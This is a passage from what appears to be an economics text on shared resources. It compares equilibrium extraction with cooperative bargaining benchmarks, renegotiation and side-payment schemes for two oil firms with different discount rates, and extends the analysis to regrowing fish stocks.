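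Missios and Plourde (1997), in *Transboundary Renewable Resource Management and Conservation Motives*, point out that the countries in this model bargain over whose preferences should guide management of the stock, not over who gets the fish. They doubt that real negotiations work this way. Members of the organization that manages fishing in the north-west Atlantic appear to bargain over shares of the total allowable catch, so Missios and Plourde build their own model around shares.

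The oil firms show how the two kinds of bargaining are related. Suppose that they must split each year's output in a fixed proportion, such as half and half. As with identical users, the proportion has no effect on the best timing. The planner chooses total output in each year in proportion to

λ₁e^(−0.02t) + λ₂e^(−0.10t)

When the firms must split each year's output in fixed shares, total extraction is the same as when they can take their oil at different times. With equal weights, the field again loses 3.3 percent in the first year, even if the impatient firm gets half of every year's output. The weights determine how fast the field is depleted, while the split determines who benefits. When the firms can choose their own timing, the weights determine both. An analyst who knows only how two countries divide their catch therefore cannot tell which weights they agreed on.

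### A joint discount rate

Rettieva describes another way to handle partners with different discount rates, which is to give the partnership a discount factor of its own. The partners choose their catches to maximize the sum of their utilities, discounted with this joint factor. One partner then receives the fraction γ of the total payoff, V, and the other receives the rest. They choose the joint factor and γ together by maximizing the Nash product

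(γV − V₁)((1 − γ)V − V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are their payoffs without cooperation.

This rule does not give the oil firms a workable compromise between 2 and 10 percent. A larger total payoff V allows a larger product, so the rule selects the joint discount rate that maximizes V. With logarithmic utility, that rate depends on the unit used to measure oil. It is about 15 percent in millions of barrels, which would deplete the field faster than the equilibrium does, and practically zero in single barrels. Dividing V into fractions also treats utility as if the firms could transfer it like money, and V is calculated with a discount rate that neither firm uses.

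In later work, Rettieva and Vladimir Mazalov dropped the joint factor and let the players bargain directly over their catches, discounting each player's payoff at his own rate. Bargaining once over the whole game gives the Nash bargaining solution in the table above. Rettieva prefers this solution partly because it never leaves a player worse off than without cooperation, as a weighted sum with badly chosen weights can. In a 20-period simulation of a fishery where the players bargained again each period, both gained from cooperation and more fish remained. The more patient player gained more, as the patient oil firm does.

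### Bargaining rules and actual cod quotas

Norway's cod fishery is a rare case where these rules can be compared with a division that people negotiated. Norway used two successive allocation rules to divide the catch between coastal vessels and trawlers. Armstrong (1998), in *Sharing a fish resource*, compared both with several bargaining solutions.

Neither rule closely resembled the Nash bargaining solution. Under both, each group's share changed with the size of the total catch, as it does under the Salukvadze solution, which picks the outcome closest to an ideal point where every party gets the most it could hope for. The best match was a generalized Nash solution with each group's bargaining strength set by its man-years of work. Armstrong also found that the change from the first rule to the second helped the trawlers and hurt the coastal vessels.

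The result suggests that the number of people who depend on a fishery influences how its catch is divided, which an analyst who looks only at threat points will miss. But it is limited evidence about benchmarks for over-extraction. The two fleets belong to one country and were dividing a catch whose total was already fixed, so their bargain did not determine how fast to deplete the stock. There were also several solutions to choose from, with adjustable bargaining strengths, so one was likely to come fairly close. Even if man-years did determine bargaining strength between the oil firms, the ratio would still fall between 1.21 and 1.40, because a generalized Nash solution never leaves a party worse off than at its threat point.

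### Does the benchmark reward impatience?

Critics can object that a benchmark tied to the Nash equilibrium payoffs rewards the user who does the most damage. The impatient oil firm gets 94 percent of the oil under the Nash bargaining solution because it would take most of the oil without an agreement. The patient firm gets 6 million barrels, less than the 17 million it extracts in equilibrium.

The objection becomes stronger if the impatient firm's discount rate rises from 10 to 20 percent. In equilibrium, the field would then lose 22 percent a year instead of 12. The impatient firm's share under the Nash bargaining solution would rise to more than 98 percent, and the extraction ratio would fall from 1.26 to 1.11. The firms would therefore appear to over-extract less, even though they would be depleting the field faster.

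The dispute between Canada and the European Union over turbot in the north-west Atlantic may be a real example. Ferrara and Missios report that Spanish and Portuguese vessels caught more than the European quota, which was 12.6 percent of the allowable catch in 1995. The European Union argued that Canada's quota was too large because Canada had recently landed only about a fifth of the catch. Canada replied that the overfishing had reduced its catch. Missios and Plourde report that the agreement for 1996 raised the European share to 55 percent and cut Canada's from 60 to 15 percent.

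Ferrara and Missios attribute the outcome to differences in patience. In their model, a less patient country gets a larger share of the catch now, and European interest rates were higher than Canadian ones. But a country also gets a larger share if it has the better alternative to an agreement, and they take that country to be Canada. Since these effects oppose each other, the model could have fit either outcome. The agreement is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that overfishing improved Europe's bargaining position.

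Defenders of the Nash payoffs can reply that the ratio is meant to measure only the damage done by the lack of an agreement. A firm that discounts at 20 percent would also drain a private field quickly. Most of the faster depletion in the example comes from that firm's preferences, which an agreement between the two firms would not change. Anyone who thinks oil should last longer than the firms would like needs a benchmark that counts other people, such as future generations, and no Pareto optimum between the two firms does so.

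The law sometimes supports the same starting point. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, countries whose fishing zones share a stock must negotiate in good faith, but they do not have to agree. If they don't, each manages the fish in its own zone. The non-cooperative outcome is then the legal default, and a country can insist on doing at least as well.

Where the users have no such right, the reply is much weaker. If a court held that each oil firm owns half of the field, the threat point would be the field divided into two private halves. That outcome is already Pareto optimal, so the firms would have nothing to bargain over and the ratio would be 2. The disagreement between 1.26 and 2 is therefore about what each firm is entitled to before they negotiate. Economists can calculate the consequences of either view, but they cannot use the Nash equilibrium to choose between them,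 because it describes only how the firms behave.

A bargaining benchmark also gives users a reason to lie about their discount rates. If the patient firm convinced its partner that it discounts at 5 percent instead of 2, the Nash bargaining solution would raise its share from 6 to 25 percent. The impatient firm would then get 75 percent, less than the 82 percent it needs to do as well as in the true equilibrium.

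Gråd studied this temptation in a fishery. Pretending to be impatient wins a country a larger share but leads to heavier fishing for as long as the agreement lasts, which hurts a patient country. He found that a country gains by lying in several of the cases he considered, depending on how patient the countries are, how fast the fish reproduce and how the countries set the weights. If both lie, both may be worse off than if they had told the truth. An analyst who uses the Nash bargaining solution should therefore estimate discount rates from users' behavior, such as how they borrow and invest, rather than from what they say in negotiations.

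### Reporting a range

Since a single ratio depends on a judgement about entitlements, an economist could report a range instead. The full range of Pareto optima, from 1.2 to 6, requires no such judgement but is too wide to be very useful. The individually rational range, from 1.21 to 1.40, assumes only that both firms have to agree voluntarily. The choice between bargaining solutions also matters less with this range, because all the individually rational ones fall inside it.

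Considering only individually rational plans, those both users would accept, narrows the range of ratios most when the users differ most. With discount rates of 1 and 20 percent, the ratio runs from 1.05 to 21 across all Pareto optima, but only from 1.05 to 1.10 across the individually rational ones. With rates of 4 and 6 percent, the ranges are 1.7 to 2.5 and 1.8 to 2.0. When users are very different, the less patient one accepts only plans that give him nearly all of the oil, so the plans acceptable to both differ little.

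However, a narrow range can give a false sense of precision, because it covers only uncertainty about which agreement the users would reach, not uncertainty about their discount rates, their utility functions or the equilibrium. For the oil firms, an error of a few percentage points in the impatient firm's discount rate would change the ratio about as much as moving from one end of the range to the other.

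If readers may disagree about entitlements, the ratio for an equal split belongs next to the range, with a note that the impatient firm would reject that split. It also helps to state how the oil is divided for each figure. If the patient firm's share is s, the ratio for these two firms is 12/(10 − 8s), so a reader who thinks the patient firm deserves a third of the field can calculate that the firms extract about 1.6 times as fast as they should.

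## What if partners with different discount rates can revise their plan?

The joint plans so far depend on the firms signing a contract at the start and never reopening it. But firms that discount at different rates will want to revise a plan that maximizes the sum of their payoffs, even if nothing unexpected happens. If they can keep revising it, the path they follow is no longer Pareto optimal, and the sum of their payoffs can even fall below its Nash equilibrium level.

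### Why the partners change the plan

The two oil firms discount at 2 and 10 percent a year, have logarithmic utility and share 100 million barrels. Under the equal-weights plan, each firm starts by extracting 1.67 million barrels a year. After ten years, the patient firm extracts 1.36 million a year and the impatient firm 0.61 million, and 74 million barrels remain.

Suppose the firms now meet and again maximize the sum of their payoffs, counting from year ten. The calculation is the same as before but with a smaller stock, so the firms again start by extracting equal amounts, now 1.24 million barrels a year each. The impatient firm's extraction doubles, the patient firm's falls by 9 percent, and the total rises from 1.98 to 2.48 million barrels a year.

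At the start, a unit of utility in year ten is worth 0.82 to the patient firm and 0.37 to the impatient one, so the original plan gives the patient firm more of that year's oil. Once year ten arrives, neither firm discounts it, so a unit of utility that year is worth 1 to both. The reason for favouring the patient firm then applies only to later years.

Each firm discounts at a constant rate, but the group discounts the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2003) call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. If the firms always consumed equal amounts, the group would discount utility at 6 percent a year at first and at 2.7 percent thirty years ahead. When year thirty arrived, the group would discount that year's utility at 6 percent again. People who discount this way keep postponing the savings they had planned.

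At year ten, the rest of the original plan is still Pareto-optimal for the remaining oil, so any change that helps one firm hurts the other. If changing the contract required both firms' consent, they would leave it alone. The problem arises if the firms agree to maximize the sum of their payoffs afresh at each date, because the patient firm then loses the later oil it had been waiting for.

### Committed, naive and time-consistent rules

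De-Paz and colleagues compared three ways in which partners with equal weights might manage a nonrenewable resource. In the logarithmic case with a final date T, all three use the quantity

D(T) = (1 − e^(−r₁T))/r₁ + (1 − e^(−r₂T))/r₂

Committed partners calculate a plan at the start and follow it to the end. Partner i extracts

cᵢ(t) = e^(−rᵢt) · x₀ / D(T)

Naive partners recalculate all the time, and each time they expect to stick to the new plan. They carry out only the first moment of each plan before replacing it, so partner i extracts

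cᵢ(t) = x(t) / D(T − t)

where x(t) is the stock at that moment. With no final date, D is 1/r₁ + 1/r₂, which is 60 for the oil firms. Each naive firm therefore extracts x/60, or 1.67 percent of the remaining stock a year, and the group's depletion rate is 3.33 percent.

Time-consistent partners anticipate later revisions to their plan. De-Paz and colleagues treat the partners at each date as a separate coalition, which could represent a new generation of owners. The partners within each coalition cooperate fully, but they cannot bind the next coalition. A rule is time-consistent if each coalition finds it best to follow when it expects all later coalitions to do the same. Such a rule is an equilibrium of a game between coalitions at different dates, even though partners at the same date never compete with each other.

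To find this rule for the oil firms, suppose that future coalitions extract fixed fractions of the stock. Firm i's payoff from then on is (ln x)/rᵢ plus a constant, so an extra barrel in the ground is worth 1/(rᵢx) to it. Today's coalition chooses c₁ and c₂ to maximize

ln c₁ + ln c₂ − [1/(r₁x) + 1/(r₂x)] · (c₁ + c₂)

The best choice satisfies 1/cᵢ = 60/x, so each firm extracts x/60, as the naive firms do. With logarithmic utility, the fractions that later coalitions take affect only the constants in the payoffs, so foresight does not change the extraction rate. Similarly, a user's rivals did not affect his extraction rate in the Nash equilibrium. De-Paz and colleagues proved that the naive and time-consistent rules are also the same when there is a final date.

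The calculation also explains why partners with different discount rates extract equal amounts. Their patience affects how much the coalition saves in total, but a saved barrel has the same value to the coalition whichever partner gives it up. The coalition therefore equalizes the partners' marginal utilities from current extraction, which means giving them equal amounts of oil if they have the same σ and weight.

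If the partners have different σ, their time-consistent extraction amounts also differ, and no rule of extracting fixed fractions of the stock exists. De-Paz and colleagues found that the partner with the lower σ may extract more at first and less later. The switch comes when each partner extracts one unit of the resource, so its date depends on whether the analyst measures oil in barrels or in millions of barrels. Adding utilities with different σ involves an arbitrary comparison, like the one that made "equal weights" ambiguous earlier.

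Foresight does matter when the partners share a σ other than 1. A naive firm then extracts x/(60σ). In the time-consistent rule each firm extracts the fraction α of the stock, where

α/[r₁ + 2(1 − σ)α] + α/[r₂ + 2(1 − σ)α] = 1

| σ | Each naive firm's extraction (% of stock a year) | Each time-consistent firm's extraction (% of stock a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

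A coalition that expects its successors to use up what it saves is in the same position as a user with rivals, so this foresight makes it extract more when σ is below 1 and less when σ is above 1. In an example with three partners who discount at 3, 6 and 9 percent over 50 years, de-Paz and colleagues found that the value of σ affected extraction more than foresight did.

### What each firm gets

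The table compares the equal-weights plan with commitment, the same plan without commitment, and the Nash equilibrium. Amounts are in millions of barrels. Under the revisable plan, each firm extracts x/60.

| | Committed plan | Revisable plan | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient firm's total oil | 83 | 50 | 17 |
| Impatient firm's total oil | 17 | 50 | 83 |
| Oil left after 30 years | 47 | 37 | 3 |
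| Patient firm's payoff | −24.5 | −57.8 | −265.3 |
| Impatient firm's payoff | −4.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| Sum of payoffs | −29.4 | −56.0 | −254.3 |

Revisions help the impatient firm, but it is still worse off than with no agreement. Its loss of 9.3 is equivalent to a 60 percent cut in its Nash extraction at every date. The loss is the same at every stock level because, with logarithmic utility, a smaller stock lowers the joint and Nash payoffs by the same amount. The firm therefore has no reason to wait for better terms.

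The revisable plan is therefore not individually rational, at the start or at any later date. *Time-Consistent Equilibria in a Differential Game Model with Time Inconsistent Preferences* (Marín-Solano, 2014) reports that Breton and Keoula found the same weakness in a fishery, where equal weights and different discount rates made cooperation unsustainable.

The resource equivalent reflects the loss from revisions, but the extraction ratio does not. Both joint plans start by depleting the field at 3.33 percent a year, so the ratio is 3.6 in either case. A binding plan would need only 75 million barrels to match the revisable plan's payoffs, 43 million for the patient firm and 32 million for the impatient one, so the revisable plan wastes a quarter of the field. The Nash equilibrium, which has a resource equivalent of 0.83, wastes only about a sixth.

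The revisable plan conserves far more oil than the Nash equilibrium, but distributes it badly over time. Each firm extracts as much as the other at every date, although both would prefer that the impatient firm take more now and the patient firm take more later. The Nash equilibrium also distributes oil badly, but it gives nearly all of it to the impatient firm, which prefers to extract quickly anyway.

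### When cooperation lowers the total

Judged by the sum of payoffs, the partners' own criterion, the revisable plan still beats the Nash equilibrium for the two firms. But Marín-Solano (2015), in *Group inefficiency in a common property resource game with asymmetric players*, showed that when players discount at different rates, the sum of their payoffs can be higher if cooperation is forbidden. His later paper, *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency* (2022), explains that this happens because successive coalitions play a game against one another, and its outcome is generally not Pareto optimal.

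The oil game can produce such a reversal, but not when every firm has utility ln c. With that utility, total payoffs under the revisable plan exceed the Nash total by at least (N − 1 − ln N) Σ 1/rᵢ, and the gain equals this bound when the firms are identical. A reversal becomes possible when the firms differ in their stakes as well as their discount rates.

Suppose a small firm discounts at 1 percent and has utility ln c, while a large firm discounts at 20 percent and has utility 650 ln c. A given percentage rise in its own extraction is then worth 650 times as much to the large firm as to the small one. This difference affects any plan that maximizes the sum of their payoffs, but not the Nash equilibrium, where the small firm extracts 1 percent of the stock a year and the large firm extracts 20 percent.

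| | Nash equilibrium | Revisable plan | Committed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm's initial extraction (% of stock a year) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Large firm's initial extraction (% of stock a year) | 20 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Small firm's share of all the oil | 4.8% | 0.15% | 3% |
| Small firm's gain over Nash | 0 | −194 | 1,649 |
| Large firm's gain over Nash | 0 | 156 | 64 |
| Sum of gains | 0 | −38 | 1,713 |

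Under commitment, the small firm gets very little at first because a barrel used now is worth much more to the large firm. In return, 3 percent of the field stays in the ground for the small firm to use slowly after the large firm has finished its share, and both firms gain. Without commitment, each new coalition puts the large firm's current needs first, so the large firm keeps extracting 19.4 percent of the remaining oil each year, including the oil meant for its partner. The small firm therefore gives up oil early and never gets the oil reserved for it.

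With these discount rates, the revisable plan has a lower sum than the Nash equilibrium whenever the large firm's stake is between about 320 and 1,100 times the small firm's. For two firms with logarithmic utility, this reversal can occur only if one discount rate is at least about 12.5 times the other, whatever their stakes. Few pairs of oil companies would meet both conditions.

Reversals can occur under milder conditions in other games. In Marín-Solano's 2022 paper, countries benefit from their own emissions and suffer from the total stock of pollution. Suppose two countries each get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their own emissions, and a unit of pollution does ten times as much discounted damage to the second as to the first. By his formulas, the joint rule cuts the first country's emissions from 10 units to 0.9 and the second's from 1 to 0.9. If the first country discounts at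 1 percent and the second at 10 percent, the first loses 148 and the second gains 91, so the sum of their payoffs falls by 57. This sum falls whenever the second country's discount rate is more than about six times the first's.

### What the joint rule can still tell us

The revisable plan can have a lower sum than another feasible plan because no coalition chooses the whole plan to maximize that sum. Each coalition chooses only its own extraction, doing the best it can given what later coalitions will do. In the example with the small and large firms, every coalition would prefer both firms to play the Nash equilibrium forever rather than follow the joint rule forever. But if later coalitions will follow the rule anyway, today's coalition cannot raise the sum by departing from it.

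An analyst who uses this rule as the benchmark therefore does not measure the loss from failing to agree. The small and large firms deplete the field at 21 percent a year in equilibrium and 19.4 percent under the revisable plan, an extraction ratio of 1.08. The usual interpretation is that the firms extract too fast without an agreement, but the sum of their payoffs is higher without one. The ratio gives a correct prediction of what would happen to the stock if the firms cooperated but could not commit. To show waste, the analyst needs to compare the equilibrium with a Pareto optimum, which in these games means a committed plan.

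The revisable rule is still the more realistic forecast in some settings. Marín-Solano's examples are a family that must decide together how to spend money and partners who would get nothing without cooperating. Both groups are certain to keep cooperating but may have no way to bind their future decisions.

### Binding contracts and divided fields

The simplest remedy is a contract that fixes each firm's extraction at every future date and can change only if both firms agree. The drawback is that it must be enforced for a very long time. Under the equal-weights plan, the impatient firm would be down to 11,000 barrels a year after 50 years, with 31 million barrels still in the field, and somebody would have to stop it from pumping more. Requiring both firms to agree also makes it harder to respond to new information, such as a discovery that the reserve is smaller than they thought.

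Even if both firms accept the terms at the start, their agreement still needs enforcement. De-Paz and colleagues distinguish two problems. The coalition may want to recalculate its plan, or one partner may do better by leaving. Alain Haurie proved in 1976 that the Nash bargaining solution typically has the second problem when the game continues over time.

The oil firms illustrate Haurie's result. Under the one-off Nash bargaining solution, the impatient firm gets 94 percent of the oil and gains from signing the contract. But it uses up its oil faster than its partner does, and after about 16 years its claim has shrunk to 82 percent of what remains. From then on, it would do better to abandon the contract and pump from the patient firm's oil as well.

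An irreversible split of the stock would solve both problems, because a sole owner with a constant discount rate has no reason to revise its plan.

The split is hard to make physically, because oil and groundwater flow towards whoever pumps hardest and fish swim across boundaries. The firms could instead track lifetime quotas in barrels, but they would need reliable meters and a good estimate of the reserve. They would also need protection against a change of rules, because after 20 years the impatient firm would have used 86 percent of its own oil and would have a strong reason to lobby for a new division.

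### Bargaining again at every date

Partners who can't avoid renegotiating can build renegotiation into the agreement. In 2006, Gerhard Sorger proposed recursive Nash bargaining, in which two partners bargain in every period over how much each extracts, taking into account the result of later bargaining. The bargaining therefore determines the partners' weights in the joint objective, and these weights can change with the stock. *Discrete-time bioresorce management problem with asymmetric players* (2013) applies the method to a fishery whose users have different discount factors.

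Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí later extended the idea to continuous time in two studies, which make different assumptions about what happens if talks fail. *An agreeable collusive equilibrium in differential games with asymmetric players* (2020) assumes that the partners then play the Nash equilibrium forever. *A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (2021) assumes that they play non-cooperatively for only a very short time before negotiating again.

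With the permanent threat, a partner's weight at any moment is

λᵢ = ηᵢ / (Vᵢ − Wᵢ)

where ηᵢ is his bargaining strength, Vᵢ his payoff from continued cooperation and Wᵢ his Nash payoff. A partner who gains little from the agreement gets a high weight, which keeps him from leaving. In many games the weights shift as the stock falls. For the oil firms they stay constant, because each firm's gain is the same at every stock level.

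The table shows the results of both methods for the firms that discount at 2 and 10 percent, with equal bargaining strengths. A firm's factor is again the number by which it would have to multiply its Nash extraction at every date to be as well off as under that row's plan. The first row is a binding contract, under which the depletion rate changes over time, so the rate shown applies only at the start.

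| Agreement | Depletion rate (% a year) | Extraction ratio | Patient firm's factor | Impatient firm's factor | Resource equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off Nash bargain, binding | 9.5 | 1.26 | 8.9 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Repeated bargaining, permanent threat | 8.2 | 1.47 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Repeated bargaining, brief threat | 7.6 | 1.58 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Equal weights, revisable | 3.3 | 3.6 | 63 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

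Under both forms of repeated bargaining, both firms are better off at every date than in the Nash equilibrium. The firms waste 6 to 9 percent of the field, compared with 25 percent under the revisable equal-weights plan. Most of the loss falls on the patient firm, which can no longer trade early oil for later oil. It does better when the threat is a brief breakdown, because a permanent one would hurt it more than its partner and it would settle for less to avoid that.

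Marín-Solano explains that the permanent threat guarantees each partner at least his Nash payoff, but is credible only if the partners would never talk again. The brief threat is credible but does not guarantee that every partner does better than under permanent Nash play, although both oil firms do.

Repeated bargaining is also harder to analyse. Marín-Solano points out that once weights can vary with the stock, even partners with equal discount rates may want to revise their plans. The standard methods for finding an optimal plan then fail for them too.

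### Payments spread over time

When payoffs are in money, the partners can use a payment schedule that gives each of them a reason to continue at every intermediate date. At each date, a partner's remaining payments and profits must be worth at least what he would earn by leaving. The mathematician Leon Petrosyan developed this approach, and *Cooperative differential games with transferable payoffs* (2018) describes how to design such schedules.

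Suppose again that a unit of utility is worth a million dollars to either oil firm. Under the revisable equal-weights plan, the impatient firm is 9.3 million dollars worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, and the patient firm is 208 million better off. A single payment of 20 million at the start would more than compensate the impatient firm, but the firm could take the money and go back to pumping as before.

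The patient firm can solve this by paying the impatient firm every year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the impatient firm's loss is equivalent to losing $0.93 million a year forever. At 2 percent, the patient firm's gain is equivalent to receiving $4.15 million a year forever. Any constant yearly payment between these amounts makes both firms better off than in the Nash equilibrium. Neither firm's gain or loss from the plan depends on the stock, so the same payment still leaves both better off as the field is depleted.

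A payment schedule can make cooperation worthwhile for both firms even when cooperation lowers the sum of their payoffs. Under the revisable plan, the small firm lost 194 million dollars and the large one gained 156 million, so the large firm's gain was too small to cover its partner's loss with a single payment at the start. But the small firm would accept 1.9 million dollars a year, and the large firm would pay up to 31 million. Because their discount rates differ, a promise of a million dollars a year forever is worth 100 million to the small firm and costs the large one only 5 million.

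Yearly payments must last as long as the agreement. After a century, each of the two original oil firms would extract only about 60,000 barrels a year, and the patient firm would still owe at least 0.93 million dollars annually. It would have to stay solvent, and its partner would have to be able to detect extra pumping and respond by ending cooperation. As with a single side payment, the method also assumes that the firms cannot borrow and lend freely.

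## Does the gap look the same for resources that regrow?

Users of a resource that regrows usually extract it too fast as well, and in several standard models the extraction ratio is the same as for an oil reserve. But while two oil firms that pump too fast still produce all 100 million barrels, only earlier, overfishing by two countries leaves fewer fish to breed, so they catch less in the long run and may wipe out the stock. In some cases, though, separate decisions do no harm, or leave more fish than a joint plan would.

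### The Great Fish War

Levhari and Mirman developed the best-known model of this kind in *The Great Fish War* (1980), with international conflicts over fishing rights in mind. Two countries fish the same stock once a season. If they leave y fish in the sea, the next season starts with a stock of y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. An unfished stock settles at 1. With α = 0.5, a stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5 and a stock of 0.81 grows to 0.9. The lower α is, the faster the fish recover. Each country has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of β per season.

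We can solve this game much like the oil game. A stock that is 1 percent larger allows a catch that is 1 percent larger this season, α percent larger next season, α² percent larger the season after, and so on. After discounting, the stock is therefore worth V(x) = A ln x + B, where

A = 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + … = 1/(1 − αβ)

A country should fish until the marginal utility of its catch, 1/c, equals the discounted value of one more fish left in the sea, αβA/y. This gives c = y(1 − αβ)/(αβ). When both countries do this, they leave the fraction αβ/(2 − αβ) of the stock, while a joint plan leaves αβ.

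With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the countries catch 69 percent of the stock each season in equilibrium and 53 percent under a joint plan, for an extraction ratio of 1.31. The stock settles at about 0.31 in equilibrium and 0.475 under the plan. Starting from an unfished stock, the competing countries catch more than they would under the plan for two seasons. They catch less in every later season, and 14 percent less in the long run.

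The joint plan here maximizes the sum of the countries' payoffs, but other Pareto weights would give the same ratio. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, show that when the countries discount equally, the weights determine only how they divide the catch. They also study present-biased users, who apply an extra discount to all later seasons. By their formulas, a single owner whose extra discount is one half fishes exactly as hard as two competing countries without the bias. If both competing countries have this bias, they catch 82 percent of the stock and the joint plan catches 69 percent, so the ratio falls to 1.18 even though the countries fish harder in both cases.

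### Faster regrowth narrows the gap

The table shows how the gap depends on α when β is 0.95. The last column is the percentage by which each country would have to increase its equilibrium catch in every season to be as well off as under a joint plan with equal shares.

| α | Total catch in equilibrium (% of stock) | Total catch under the plan (% of stock) | Extraction ratio | Long-run stock, equilibrium / plan | Value of an agreement (% of catch) |
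|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87 | 76 | 1.13 | 0.51 / 0.62 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 53 | 1.31 | 0.31 / 0.475 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 29 | 1.55 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 20 |
| 1 (no regrowth) | 9.5 | 5 | 1.90 | 0 / 0 | 33 |

When fish recover quickly, next season's stock depends little on how many the countries leave behind. Even a single owner then has little reason to limit the catch, so competition does less damage.

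The resource equivalent is a poor measure of this damage. With α = 0.5, it is 0.31, so the countries would give up 69 percent of the initial stock to get an agreement. But the agreement is worth only 12 percent of their catch. The two figures differ because fish lost at the start grow back. Because oil doesn't regrow, a given percentage of the stock was worth the same percentage of extraction at every date for the two oil firms.

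### Countries that differ

If the countries have different discount factors, each one still equates the marginal utility of its catch with its own value of a fish left in the sea. Country i then catches the fraction

kᵢ / (1 + k₁ + k₂), where kᵢ = (1 − αβᵢ)/(αβᵢ)

With α = 0.5 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, the patient country catches 32 percent of the stock and the impatient one 37 percent.

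As sole owners, the countries would catch 51 and 55 percent. The total first-season catch in any Pareto-optimal plan lies between these figures, so the extraction ratio is between 1.26 and 1.36. Without regrowth, the same two discount factors would give a range of 1.2 to 5.8. Regrowth makes the choice of Pareto optimum much less important here because the effect of leaving an extra fish halves every season, so the countries' views of the distant future hardly matter.

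Differences in demand can make the choice matter again. In *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, Masoudi and Santugini (2014) give country i the utility gᵢ ln c, where gᵢ is the size of its demand. If demand is constant, both countries catch the same amount in equilibrium, however much their demands differ. A joint plan that maximizes the sum of their payoffs gives more to the country with the larger demand, but the total catch is the same as if their demands were equal.

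Growing demand changes the total catch. Suppose both countries have a demand of 1 this season, and the second country's demand will double next season and stay there. In equilibrium, the second country cuts its catch from 34 to 21 percent of the stock to save fish for later. The first country raises its catch from 34 to 42 percent because it expects the second to take more in future. Under the joint plan that maximizes the sum of payoffs, both countries would cut back. Relative to that plan, this season's extraction ratio rises from 1.31 to 1.47. Relative to other Pareto optima, it could be anywhere from 1.19 to 1.75, because growing demand makes a country value later catches more, as patience does.

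### Clemhout and Wan's fishery

Clemhout and Wan's 1985 fishery model uses continuous time. The fish follow Gompertz growth, so a stock of size x grows at the rate b·x·ln(1/x), with x scaled so that an unfished stock is 1. Observing such a stock once a season would give the growth law in the Great Fish War, with α = e^(−b).

The effect of an extra fish fades at the rate b, and users with logarithmic utility discount it at the rate r. Each user therefore extracts the fraction r + b of the stock, whatever the others do. A joint plan extracts r + b in total, so the extraction ratio for N users is N. Each user's lost payoff is also the same as for an oil reserve. For two users, an agreement benefits each user as much as a 36 percent increase in catch at every date, however fast the fish regrow.

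The Great Fish War has a lower ratio because the countries fish only once a season, and a season works as a short commitment, as in the oil game. With the same fish and preferences, the ratio rises from 1.31 with yearly seasons to 1.89 with monthly ones, and to 2 when the countries can fish at any time. Under continuous fishing, the long-run stock is 0.12 in equilibrium and 0.34 under the plan.

Clemhout and Wan's paper, *Dynamic common property resources and environmental problems*, covers several interacting resources at once. For each of them, the equilibrium harvest is still proportional to the stock. To see what interaction does, suppose that one species eats another, that two users fish both, and that their utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two catches. Let the growth equations be

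d(ln x₁)/dt = −0.25 ln x₁ − 0.15 ln x₂

d(ln x₂)/dt = 0.15 ln x₁ − 0.25 ln x₂

before fishing, where x₁ is the prey and x₂ the predator. With a discount rate of 5 percent, each user extracts prey at a rate of 25 percent a year and predators at 75 percent. Without the interaction, both rates would be 30 percent. Users spare the prey because it feeds the predators, and they fish the predators harder because predators eat the prey.

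The extraction ratio is 2 for both species. But the prey stock settles at 3.2 times its unfished level in equilibrium and only 1.8 times under a joint plan, because the competing users have removed nearly all of the predators. The predator stock falls to 0.5 percent of its unfished level in equilibrium and to 7 percent under the plan. Someone who counted only the prey might wrongly conclude that the users fish too little.

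Clemhout and Wan also considered corrective taxes. In the one-species fishery, a tax that took 20 percent of every catch would not change how much anyone catches, because with logarithmic utility it lowers a user's payoff by the same amount whatever he catches. A tax in money can work if it charges each user for the loss he causes the others. For two users, that loss in utility is 1/[(r + b)x] per unit of catch, so the tax has to double whenever the stock halves.

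Extinction risk can make competition more harmful. If a disease has a 2 percent chance of wiping out the stock each year, however many fish there are, users act as if their discount rate were 2 percentage points higher. They fish faster with or without an agreement, and the ratio remains N. But small stocks may be more vulnerable, and then over-extraction also raises the risk of extinction. In *Common-Property Exploitations under Risks of Resource Extinctions*, Clemhout and Wan derived conditions under which joint management increases both the long-run stock and its chances of survival. These conditions do not depend on a particular growth law or utility function.

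### Linked fishing grounds

Fish also move between places, and each user may have access to only one. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* solves such a game for a network of sites. Some sites have one user each, and the others are reserves. Growth at every site depends on the total stock. The benchmark is a planner who maximizes the sum of the users' payoffs.

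The study pairs each of three growth laws with a suitable utility function, so that extraction stays proportional to the total stock. In all three cases, the extraction ratio for N users follows the same formula as for an oil reserve, Nσ / [1 − N(1 − σ)]. The ratio does not depend on how fast the resource regrows or how the sites are laid out.

The same ratio can do much more damage to a fish stock than to an oil reserve. The results below assume logistic growth, with the stock growing at 40 percent a year when it is small and not at all at its carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can support. The matching utility function has σ = 2, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

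| Number of users | Extraction in equilibrium (% of stock a year) | Extraction under the planner (% of stock a year) | Extraction ratio | Long-run stock in equilibrium (% of capacity) | Long-run stock under the planner (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 22.5 | 1.33 | 25 | 44 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 1.67 | 6 | 44 |
| 8 | 40 | 22.5 | 1.78 | 0 | 44 |

With σ = 2, eight users are enough to catch fish as fast as they can reproduce, and the stock dwindles to nothing. This happens even though the extraction ratio levels off below 2 as the group grows, a limit that seemed reassuring for oil. An analyst who reports the ratio for a renewable resource should therefore also report how close extraction is to the maximum growth rate.

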